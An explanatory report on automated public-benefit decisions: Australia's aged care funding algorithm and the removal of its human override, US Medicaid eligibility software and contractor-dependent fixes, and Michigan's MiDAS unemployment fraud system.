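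An assessment delegate, a person with the legal power to approve the result, then makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked officials what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the level. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She described the human decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers represent the person accurately.

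### How the override disappeared

Staff could override the tool in an early trial in 2022, when actors played older people in a "living lab" overseen by Flinders University. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data for the department, understood that further testing would help decide how much final responsibility for funding a human would keep. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting the results affect funding directly. Its review did not cover whether the system performed well enough to work without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also found that assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

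The Senate inquiry heard that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, the senior official for home support, would say only that the decision was "made by government". Assessors learned of it much later. According to Liao, early departmental guidance had promised them an override, and a separate Senate hearing revealed that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing it.

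The released emails show that the department settled the details late. Officials agreed on a summary of the override rules on 14 October 2025 and were still discussing example scenarios on 19 and 20 October. A new edition of the assessment manual, which told assessors not to override ongoing home support levels, was due on 31 October, the day before the program began.

In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department described the new wording as a clarification. Officials were blunter in their list of likely questions, one of which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The prepared answer relied on the 22,000 trial assessments. But Taylor Fry had reviewed only the trial data, not the model the department was building from it, and had urged the department not to rely solely on Taylor Fry's opinion.

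The Senate evidence and the emails are compatible if ministers chose the policy in 2024 and officials worked out only in late 2025 how little discretion the new Rules allowed. The department blacked out most of the legal discussion, so its reasons for telling assessors so late remain unclear.

The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for other decisions. They may override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home if they are not also recommending ongoing home support. They may not use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department also ruled out overrides for First Nations people and told assessors to consider the culturally appropriate tests within the tool instead.

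An assessor who overrides a result has to enter a reason. From 1 November the department planned to monitor these reasons for breaches of the new guidance and raise any breaches with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an organisation that depends on a government contract has a strong reason to discourage its staff from making overrides that might break the guidance.

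### Consistency within a limited budget

The department's main argument against overrides is fairness between applicants. Pugh told the inquiry that under the old program, people with similar clinical needs received vastly different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, then the highest level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some regions may have frailer applicants than others, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

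Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package money as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they cannot find anyone to provide the care. Head Topics reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, later attributed the government's own A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year to providers' limited capacity.

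Cost is the other part of the argument. If assessors raised 5,000 people by one level each, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 a person, this would cost between A$26.5 million and A$100 million a year. That is small beside an aged care budget of A$44 billion, but if the money for packages is fixed, other people have to wait longer for theirs. Assessors don't see the other people waiting, so it is reasonable for the government to want some limit on assessors' generosity.

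Even so, a fixed rule makes the levels consistent only if assessors fill in the form consistently. One assessor may record that a man can shower alone, while another notices that he manages it only on good days and records that he needs help. The algorithm may then assign the same man different levels. "The IAT is only as strong as the information entered into it," Pugh said. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, accused the department of having "missed the point" when it blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Both may be partly right, since either a bad entry or a bad rule can produce a wrong result.

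The department could also have kept a limited override, for instance by requiring a second signature or capping the change at one level. The software already prompts for a reason. A record of those reasons would have shown the department which kinds of cases the algorithm handled badly, and so which rules to review first. Under the ban, it has much less of this information. Officials could not tell the Senate inquiry how often delegates had challenged a result.

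### Changing the answers instead of the result

Since the program began, the department has offered several other ways to deal with a level that looks wrong. Most correct the algorithm's inputs, and the algorithm still calculates the level.

Internal review was available from the start. The older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. According to the department's talking points, the Rules do not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the tool's. If this also binds the reviewer, a review can correct a wrong answer but must still apply the tool's rule, even if that rule is wrong. Delegates who notice an error after the decision have 42 days to request a correction.

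At first an assessor could not change an assessment after finalising it, even if they had left something out. Since 29 June 2026 a delegate has been able to send it back to the assessor before making the final decision. The assessor amends the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees both the old and new results. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the assessment tool, who called the change a potential workaround that saved the department from "having to admit there's a problem".

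Editing can correct a wrong or incomplete assessment with far less effort than a review, but it also makes it easier to aim for a particular result. In the same month, the department began showing assessors more of how their answers affect the level. A conscientious assessor who believes a level is too low can now see which answers might raise it and, if the delegate returns the assessment, has an official way to change them. The department can compare the two versions, but it may struggle to tell a better description of the person from one adjusted to reach a particular level.

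In July the government announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department when the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao reports that assessors may amend their entries but that the algorithm still sets the funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people through the aged care system, called the route "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked for clearer rules on appeals.

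On 16 October the government announced a further review route, for exceptional circumstances, and expects to open it in January 2027. How much it adds will depend on whether the person deciding these cases is allowed to set a different level or only to ask for better answers.

| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Timing | Can the level differ from the algorithm's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The department, at the older person's request | Disagreement with the decision | Request within 28 days; 383 of 989 requests still open in early June 2026 | Probably not, if the Rules bind the reviewer |
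| Reopening and editing | Delegate returns the assessment, assessor amends it, algorithm runs again | Missing or wrong information | Before the final decision, since 29 June 2026 | No |
| Escalation | Assessor refers the case to the department | Complex case where level and needs do not match | Announced July 2026; no deadline reported | No |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Not yet reported | Exceptional circumstances | Expected January 2027 | Not yet clear |
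| Override proposed by the Ombudsman | Assessment delegate | Result clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | When the delegate makes the decision | Yes |

In one hypothetical case, an assessor forgets to record that Mrs A has fallen twice this year. The delegate spots the omission and returns the form, and the algorithm may then give her a higher level within days. In another, Mrs B has an unusual combination of conditions that the algorithm scores too low. Her answers are complete and accurate, so editing them cannot help her. A reviewer who must follow the Rules will confirm the level. Escalation will alert the department to the problem, but if the algorithm's result remains final, she will stay at the same level unless someone enters a false answer. An override would help her straight away, provided the delegate recognised the problem.

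If the level is A$12,000 a year too low and correcting it takes four months, Mrs B goes without about A$4,000 worth of care in the meantime.

### Reading the review figures

The department had received 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. If the newer figure covers the seven months to early June, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 141. The increase warrants attention, but it does not show that the new system makes ten times as many mistakes. News coverage may have prompted more people to apply, and assessors who can no longer change a result may be sending more people to review. The department also counts requests about assessment organisations' decisions in general, so some may not concern the funding level.

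By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Liao gives the outcomes for 541 of them:

| Outcome, to early June 2026 | Requests | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

These figures include no explanation for the remaining 65 finalised requests. The department changed the outcome of 132 of the 224 requests it decided on their merits, or 59%. Those 132 were 24% of all 541 requests.

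The 59% figure better shows how disputes ended once the department had examined them. The 24% figure is closer to what someone could expect when they applied, although how close depends on why 215 people withdrew. Some may have got what they wanted through a new assessment, and others may have given up, moved into a residential home or died. The 24% figure counts all these withdrawals the same, even though only the first kind is a success for the person.

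When Pugh gave evidence earlier in 2026, the department had finalised 181 of around 800 requests and changed the decision in 24, or 13% of those finalised. If the earlier and later counts use the same definitions, the department changed the decision in 108 of the next 425, or about 25%. Early figures can mislead if the department closes simple or invalid requests first and takes longer over disputes that lead to a change.

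These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate, because the people who asked for a review were not a random sample. They had to suspect a mistake and be well enough to challenge it within 28 days, or have someone who could do so for them. Dividing by all assessments would not solve this, because it would count everyone who did not ask for a review as correctly assessed. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At the same pace, they would have completed about 117,000 in seven months, and 132 changed decisions would be roughly 0.1% of them.

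A review may also change a decision for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as a wrong answer entered by the assessor. Because reviewers are bound by the Rules, they have to confirm a level like Mrs B's even if it is clinically wrong. To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would have to reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then compare their levels with the tool's.

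### The Ombudsman's findings

Pressure for an outside investigation grew in early 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. In mid-April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced that he would investigate the tool. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight essential in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the factors that too often speed up older people's decline.

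Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes him as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This is awkward for the department, because consistency was its main reason for removing the override.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report dealt with administration and law. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The report therefore cannot show whether the tool is more accurate than the assessors it constrains.

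Anderson found that the evidence offered for the tool was weaker than it looked. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and the more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which had led to changes in the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. These claims can both be true, because the department had a great deal of data on how assessors answered the questions but had not tested the current algorithm under the current law, with no override, before people's funding depended on it.

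The department had also failed to enforce the quality controls in its contracts or verify that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, UA.News reports. Anderson criticised it for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. These findings weaken the department's claim that good answers produce good results, since it had not made sure that the people giving the answers were qualified. If some assessors lack the required training, the government should check qualifications before it lets them override the algorithm's decisions.

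Anderson found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, the first of which included calls for plain explanations and published rules. He said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. In an email on 19 October 2025, two weeks before the program began, a departmental official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official seems to have meant that the equations were simple enough to inspect, while Anderson was concerned that people outside the department could not see how answers became results. The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

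Reproducing a result is a demanding but sensible test. An adviser who could run a client's answers through the published formula would know whether to challenge an answer or the rule applied to it. Without the third layer's equations, the adviser could follow only part of the calculation.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Anderson doubted that this process was enough. He welcomed the exceptional-circumstances route but still wanted the law changed.

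He also concluded that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them. The timing of the October 2025 emails is consistent with his conclusion. The failure he described resembles the confusion between legal and policy staff over unemployment payments.

### The bill and the independent review

Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill in the Senate in 2026 that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when they judge on clinical grounds that it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used. In June the bill's prospects depended on senators outside the main parties, according to HelloCare (2026).

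The two proposals differ in who could override the tool and on what grounds. Ruston's bill would give the power to assessors, who have met the person, while Anderson's recommendation would give it to delegates, who review the assessor's work. Delegates are better placed to compare cases and control costs, but they rely on the assessor's account. The bill's test is whether the tool is wrong. Anderson's "best interests" test is broader and could justify a higher level for someone whose answers the algorithm scored as its designers intended.

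The government may not need a new Act to restore at least part of the override. The Aged Care Act requires decisions on levels to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules, and the department cites section 81-10 of those Rules as the obstacle. If the department is right, ministers could remove the obstacle by amending the Rules, which is usually faster than passing a bill.

In late November 2026 a Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms. The committee was also concerned about a priority mechanism for people with complex needs that the department had introduced weeks earlier. Officials said they were reviewing it, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

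The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets both funding levels and priority. It expects to publish the review and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027, at least fourteen months after the program began. If the reviewers find that the algorithm has systematically underestimated some kinds of need, the department will have to decide what to do about everyone assessed in the meantime. Ruston's bill would give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to a new assessment if they believe the algorithm got theirs wrong, but this would leave out anyone who did not know there was something to challenge.

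## US Medicaid eligibility systems changed through contractors

Medicaid is a joint federal and state program that provides health insurance to Americans with low incomes. Together with the Children's Health Insurance Program, it covers almost 75 million people, according to NAMD (2026), the association of the state officials who run Medicaid.

Each state has its own software for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid. The software mainly applies fixed rules. In half the states, the consulting firm Deloitte has contracts to design, develop or operate it. The states own these systems, but a state that wants to correct a rule often has to order the work from a contractor, pay for it and wait.

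### How the software renews or ends coverage

When someone applies, the system collects details such as income, age and household members, checks them against sources such as state wage records, and applies the limits for each eligibility category. Children, for example, usually have a higher income limit than their parents.

The state later has to check whether the person still qualifies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, requires the state to try first with the records it already holds. Officials call this an ex parte or automatic renewal. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) sets out the steps. If the records are sufficient, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice. Otherwise, it sends a form asking only for the missing information. People whose eligibility depends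 mainly on income get at least 30 days to return the form.

If the state doesn't receive the renewal form, it ends the person's coverage without finding them ineligible. This is called a procedural termination. The letter may have gone to an old address. Automatic renewal protects eligible people who would not respond, so a fault at that step can end someone's coverage even though the state's own records show that they qualify.

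### A change request from start to finish

Suppose a caseworker in an invented state notices that a nine-year-old boy has lost his coverage because his mother did not return a form. The family's income is 180% of the federal poverty level, and the limit is 133% for the mother and 255% for the boy, so the wage records had already shown that he qualified. An analyst finds that the software renews a household's coverage only if every member qualifies.

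State staff specify that the corrected software should test each person against their own limit, renew everyone who passes and ask for information only about the rest. They also have to draft a notice telling a family that one member has been renewed but the state needs information about another. The contractor then estimates 1,200 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $180,000. If the federal government pays 90%, as CMS offered to do for approved corrections in 2023, the state's share is $18,000.

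The price is therefore a smaller obstacle than the wait for contract hours. Contracts cap the hours or updates available each year, so states have to prioritize some fixes over others, according to KFF Health News, a health policy newsroom. The invented state has 3,000 hours left this year, and a new federal rule with a legal deadline needs 2,500 of them. Specifying and pricing the correction takes six weeks, and the state then waits three months for the next year's hours.

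Programming and testing take another two months. Testers run made-up families through the new version and rerun old cases whose results should stay the same. They also check the notices and the links to other benefit programs. The contractor releases the correction at the end of September, almost seven months after the caseworker spotted the error.

In the meantime, staff can list the households that have not returned a form and renew the eligible members by hand. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 households a month take 750 hours, the full-time work of five or six people. Over seven months this adds up to 5,250 hours, more than four times the hours the contractor needs for the correction. The workaround also fails if the list leaves out some of the affected families, or if the software cancels the manual renewals the next time it runs.

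### Contracts worth hundreds of millions

Deloitte's contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states are worth at least $6 billion, according to an analysis of state contracts published in Fortune (2024). The same investigation found that errors in these systems can cost millions of dollars and take years to fix. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reports that Deloitte has operated Michigan's Medicaid system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million. That system is separate from the state's unemployment software.

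These totals cover years of building and running large systems, often for several benefit programs. They show how much a state would have to replace if it left its contractor, but not what a single correction costs. Georgia's 2014 contract with Deloitte was worth $528 million by January 2023. A year later, state officials wrote that the system "lacks flexibility and adaptability", according to KFF Health News. The federal government pays most of the cost of such contracts, which may also weaken a state's incentive to bargain.

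Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's national human services division, replied that the states own the technology, direct its operation and decide on the policies it carries out. He called a legal nonprofit's allegations against the company "without merit". His description is accurate but incomplete. A state chooses which corrections to order, and it can choose badly, but even when it decides a correction is urgent, it still depends on the contractor's programmers and on the hours left in the contract.

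Smith also said that Deloitte addresses problems state by state instead of sending one fix to every system. States have different rules and customised software, so a patch that works in one state could break something in another. Deloitte could still warn its other clients about a fault so that they can check for it. Without such warnings, each state may discover the same mistake only after wrongly ending people's coverage.

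WNYC reports that Michigan denied Medicaid to a woman who needed expensive treatment and had lost her private insurance. An attorney helped her overturn the denial and attributed it to an IT error. As with the Universal Credit appeals, a successful challenge like hers does not correct the software for anyone else.

### The household error of 2023

The fault in the invented example also occurred in real systems, and it affected most of the country. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled in return for extra federal money. In 2023 they resumed regular renewals and had to recheck everyone, which put far more families through the automatic step.

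On 30 August 2023 CMS (2023) announced that it believed a number of states had programmed their systems to renew coverage for whole families together instead of for each person individually. Children were harmed most often. The income limit for adults in most states was at or below 133% of the poverty level, while the median limit for children was 255%, so in many households a parent needed to send more information and a child did not. A parent who had taken a better-paid job might reasonably have ignored the form, without realising that doing so also put the child's coverage at risk.

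In its letter to the states, CMS ordered them to do four things:

1. Pause procedural terminations for the people the error could affect.
2. Restore coverage for those who had already lost it, back to the date of termination.
3. Correct the software and the procedures around it.
4. Use a temporary measure to prevent further wrongful terminations until the correction was ready.

As a temporary measure, states could check the affected households by hand, suspend their renewals, or extend their coverage for up to 12 months. CMS also offered to consider other methods. A state with too many cases to check by hand could therefore protect people without hiring hundreds of caseworkers.

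The letter also required states that could not tell which people the error had affected to restore coverage for the whole household. If they chose to suspend renewals but could not identify the affected households, they had to suspend all renewals. A state with poor records would therefore have to cover some ineligible people for a while, instead of leaving eligible children uninsured while it searched its files. The Australian employment department did the opposite when it asked people with cancelled payments to send evidence that its own files lacked.

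CMS gave states two weeks, until 13 September, to report problems and plans to correct them. States that failed to comply risked losing the temporary increase in their federal funding and could eventually face fines.

On 21 September the federal health department announced that nearly 500,000 children and adults would regain their coverage, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023). The error had affected 29 states and the District of Columbia, all of which had paused procedural terminations for the people affected. Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 people, according to Georgetown CCF (2023), a university centre that studies children's health coverage. The two states therefore accounted for over 40% of the total.

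The figure of 500,000 was an early estimate, and states were still counting. It also covers everyone due to regain coverage, which could include people who had not lost it wrongly, since some states may have restored whole households. Correcting the software took longer than the pause. America's Essential Hospitals reported that Daniel Tsai, the CMS official who had signed the letter, said on the day of the announcement that the correction might take states several months. People could get their insurance back before the software was fixed.

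The states objected to the suggestion that they had simply ignored the rules. Kate McEvoy, the executive director of NAMD, replied that CMS had not raised the issue when it agreed renewal plans with the states. Some states had worked with CMS to certify their systems without any specific reference to this requirement. She also explained in *NAMD responds to ex parte issue* that some states had chosen the household approach because people on Medicaid had complained about getting several forms for one family.

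The point about certification is strong, because federal officials had approved some of the faulty systems and so shared responsibility for missing the error. The complaint about forms is a weaker defence, because a state can send one form to a household and still renew the children whose eligibility it has confirmed. The CMS letter allowed states to process a family's renewals together as long as they decided each person's eligibility separately. The programmers had apparently implemented a sensible request for less paperwork as a rule about who could keep their coverage.

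McEvoy added that parents and children who lost coverage had 90 to 120 days to return their forms and regain it if they still qualified, and that eligible people could reapply at any time. Both options reduce the harm, but the people most likely to miss a renewal form are probably also likely to miss the later deadline.

### Four years to a ruling in Tennessee

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.5 million people. In 2020, people whose coverage it had ended filed *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action against the state over TennCare's procedures and its Deloitte-built eligibility system, TEDS. Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for them on 26 August 2024 after a trial without a jury, according to Georgetown CCF's *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024).

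Many of the errors concerned Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for people with low incomes who are disabled or at least 65. Medicaid eligibility can depend on whether a person receives SSI or received it in the past. To end coverage correctly, the software has to find that history and test every category in which the person might still qualify. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), written by the enrollees' lawyers, quotes the judge's finding that TEDS "either ignored or could not assess available data" that was essential to these decisions. He also found that TennCare knew this and still closed off SSI-related categories to disabled people who qualified for them.

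The judge also found that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before it fixed system-wide errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage. A contractor may have written the faulty code, but the state agency had the authority to stop terminations while it waited for a correction.

The usual safeguards against a wrong result had also failed. Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that also represented the enrollees, reports that the court found incorrect notices, hidden policies on reconsideration and unwritten policies on appeals that contradicted the written rules. Enrollees may not know which mistake to challenge if their notice is wrong, and they can't ask the agency to reconsider a case if they don't know that it will.

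Before the trial, the state argued that it regularly sent appeals to hearings, citing 95 termination appeals that had reached a hearing and an order between January and late June 2023. In *A.M.C. et al v. Smith* (2023), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee called the state's evidence "tangential at best". The 95 cases show that appeals could reach a hearing, but the figure is of little use without the number of people who asked for a hearing and the number who had a good case but never got one.

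The court ruled that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, federal Medicaid law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The ruling affected thousands of families, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*. The judge sent the parties to mediation to work out the scope of an injunction and did not immediately order particular changes to the software. More than four years after the case began, the enrollees still had to negotiate the remedy.

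CMS had obtained a pause in 30 jurisdictions within about three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to the court, because the household error was a single fault that was easy to describe, while the Tennessee case involved several kinds of error and a dispute over the facts. CMS also controlled funding that every state needed, and it could demand a pause before anyone had established exactly who had been harmed, whereas the Tennessee enrollees first had to prove their case.

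### Reprogramming for work requirements

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires states to make a much larger change. Many adults aged 19 to 64 will have to work, volunteer or do a similar activity for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, to get or keep Medicaid. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027 in the 40 states that expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults, and in Georgia and Wisconsin, which partially expanded it. States will also have to check these people's eligibility every six months instead of once a year.

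Most states had never collected information about the employment or education of people on Medicaid. They needed new data sources, new rules for exemptions, new notices and changes to the screens that staff and enrollees use. The chief information officer of Missouri's social services department said the state's systems were "pretty old" and very difficult to change (Los Angeles Times, *States to spend millions preparing for Medicare changes*, 2026). In the same article, the Associated Press analyzed budget projections from more than 25 states and found that technology and extra staff would probably cost over $1 billion. The federal government had set aside $200 million to help.

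Documents and interviews give a closer view of the prices. CBS News' *States pay Deloitte, others millions to comply with Trump law* reports figures for five states, which add up to at least $45.6 million:

| State | Contractor | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | Changes to the Medicaid system | At least $20 million |
| Illinois | Deloitte | Changes to the eligibility system | At least $12 million |
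| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Two changes for Medicaid work requirements | Nearly $6 million |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Two changes for food aid | $4.2 million |
| Vermont | Optum | Evaluating and adding new coverage restrictions | About $1.8 million |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | Initial changes | $1.6 million |

The amounts are hard to compare because the states ordered different work. Most are also estimates from the companies that would do the work, and a state has little to check them against if no other supplier knows the code. TechTarget's *How are states preparing for Medicaid work requirements?* describes a survey which found that most states decided to stay with their current contractors, partly because choosing a new one takes time.

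Ten companies agreed to provide free and discounted products and services that CMS valued at $600 million (Akin 2026, *Work requirement deadlines strain state capability*). The discounts may lower the initial bill, but they don't give the states more staff of their own who can edit the software, and the states will have to place another order when the law next changes.

Georgia had already tried a work requirement in its own program. By October 2025 the program had cost $109 million, of which $34 million, less than a third, went to health benefits, according to WUSF (2025). Start-up costs make up a larger share of spending in a small program than they would in a national one.

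Time limited states more than money did. CMS did not publish its detailed rule until June 2026, at most seven months before the start date. The single correction in the invented example took about that long, and states had to build a whole set of rules.

One part of the specification changed while the work was under way. The law exempts people who are medically frail, and 32 states planned to identify them from insurance claims, which record diagnoses and treatment. Under the federal definition, a diagnosis was no longer enough, and a person might also need a doctor's note about their capacity to work, according to a consultant quoted by News From The States. Claims don't normally include a doctor's opinion on whether a patient can work. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge in Boston struck down the definition on 29 October 2026, according to LeadingAge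 (2026), an association of service providers for older people. With two months to go, states could not be sure which definition their software would eventually have to apply.

This supports the states' complaint that they don't cause every error. A contractor can follow its instructions exactly and still deliver software that is wrong by the time it goes live, because a federal agency or a court has changed the rule. Wage records may also be out of date or miss some kinds of work.

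### Assessing people without ending their coverage

On 13 November 2026 CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that use it must still assess people against the work requirement from January, although some reports described the option as a delay of the requirement. The new part of the software will therefore run during this period, but these states will not deny or end anyone's coverage solely because the person failed to meet the requirement.

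This gives states a chance to find errors before anyone loses insurance. Australia's health department missed such a chance when it let its home care algorithm set people's funding without first testing the final version under the new law. CMS told states to use the time to check whether their systems can handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. A state could also contact a random sample of the people its software would have cut off, to find out how many were working or exempt. The number of missing replies will be less reliable, since people have less reason to return a form when their coverage doesn't depend on it.

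Nebraska's work requirement, which started in May 2026, shows why missing replies matter. More than nine in ten people subject to the requirement and due for renewal in July and August met it, according to preliminary data in Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*. The state refused to renew coverage for 533 people, only 43 of them (8%) because they did not meet the requirement. Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. Nobody knows how many of those people would have qualified, so the software may have worked as the state intended and still cut off people entitled to coverage.

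TechTarget's *CMS gives states another 6 months to implement Medicaid work requirements* reports that states have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. By 24 November about a dozen had announced that they would, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa had declined and planned to start on 1 December, a month early. An executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run their Medicaid systems, said many states were prepared but others were vulnerable because of decades-old computer systems or outdated plans. Contractors have a commercial interest in telling states to modernise, but Missouri's own technology chief had described much the same problem.

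Medicaid enrollment could drop as it has in the food aid program SNAP, which the same law changed earlier. The number of people receiving SNAP fell by 14% nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, and by about half in Arizona. Arizona officials attributed the state's drop to difficulties in putting the new requirements in place.

The Democrats who will take control of Congress in January want to reverse the Medicaid work requirement. If they succeed, states will have to order more changes from their contractors while the software they just paid for is already assessing people.

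## Michigan and Denmark after automation was switched off

In August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using software to decide who had committed fraud, and a month later Denmark suspended all automatic collection of debts to public authorities. In Michigan, trained staff took over the fraud decisions at once, but Danish officials were still correcting debt records six years later.

### From a wage mismatch to a garnished paycheck

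In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The software followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five accused claimants, describes the process step by step.

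MiDAS checked for differences between the wages employers reported and the eligibility claimants had declared. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had opted for electronic messages and 14 if they received paper ones. If they did not answer in time, the software recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

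Many people had little chance of answering the questionnaires. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to the dormant online accounts of people whose benefits had ended long before, according to another opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. One question, reproduced in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but the agency did not explain what it suspected.

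After a fraud finding, the person received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. They also got a bill for the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If they didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded payment, and could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

A UIA examiner opened a case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, after a former employer said she had quit. By then she had not received benefits for ten months. She did not answer the questionnaire in her online account, and later admitted she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. In May 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

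Averaging wages also produced false findings, as it did in Robodebt. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. When the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, someone who had lost a job mid-quarter appeared to have unreported earnings in every week they claimed.

### Warnings inside the agency

The agency could have kept a person in the process. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, had proposed that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which might have made overrides rare, but someone would still have looked at each case. CSG's other advice was less cautious. It recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and it urged the agency to change a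 culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

Another firm, FAST Enterprises, wrote the code, but the agency alone controlled the logic trees. States that want to correct their Medicaid software often have to wait for a contractor to make the change, whereas in Michigan the main obstacle was the agency's own leadership.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that it is unclear which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, could approve any change to the system but said she knew of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". The judge was deciding whether the case should go to trial and had to read disputed evidence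 in the claimants' favour, so a jury might have viewed some of this evidence differently.

Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments, but she had no power to stop a collection. When people phoned her unit to dispute a decision, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. Escalating a dispute therefore depended on the accused person reaching another office.

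The results of appeals should also have alarmed the agency. A February 2016 audit of MiDAS by the state's Auditor General showed that the appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. A second audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Both audits came out after the agency had stopped the automated findings, but it could have seen the backlog and its losses at hearings as they happened.

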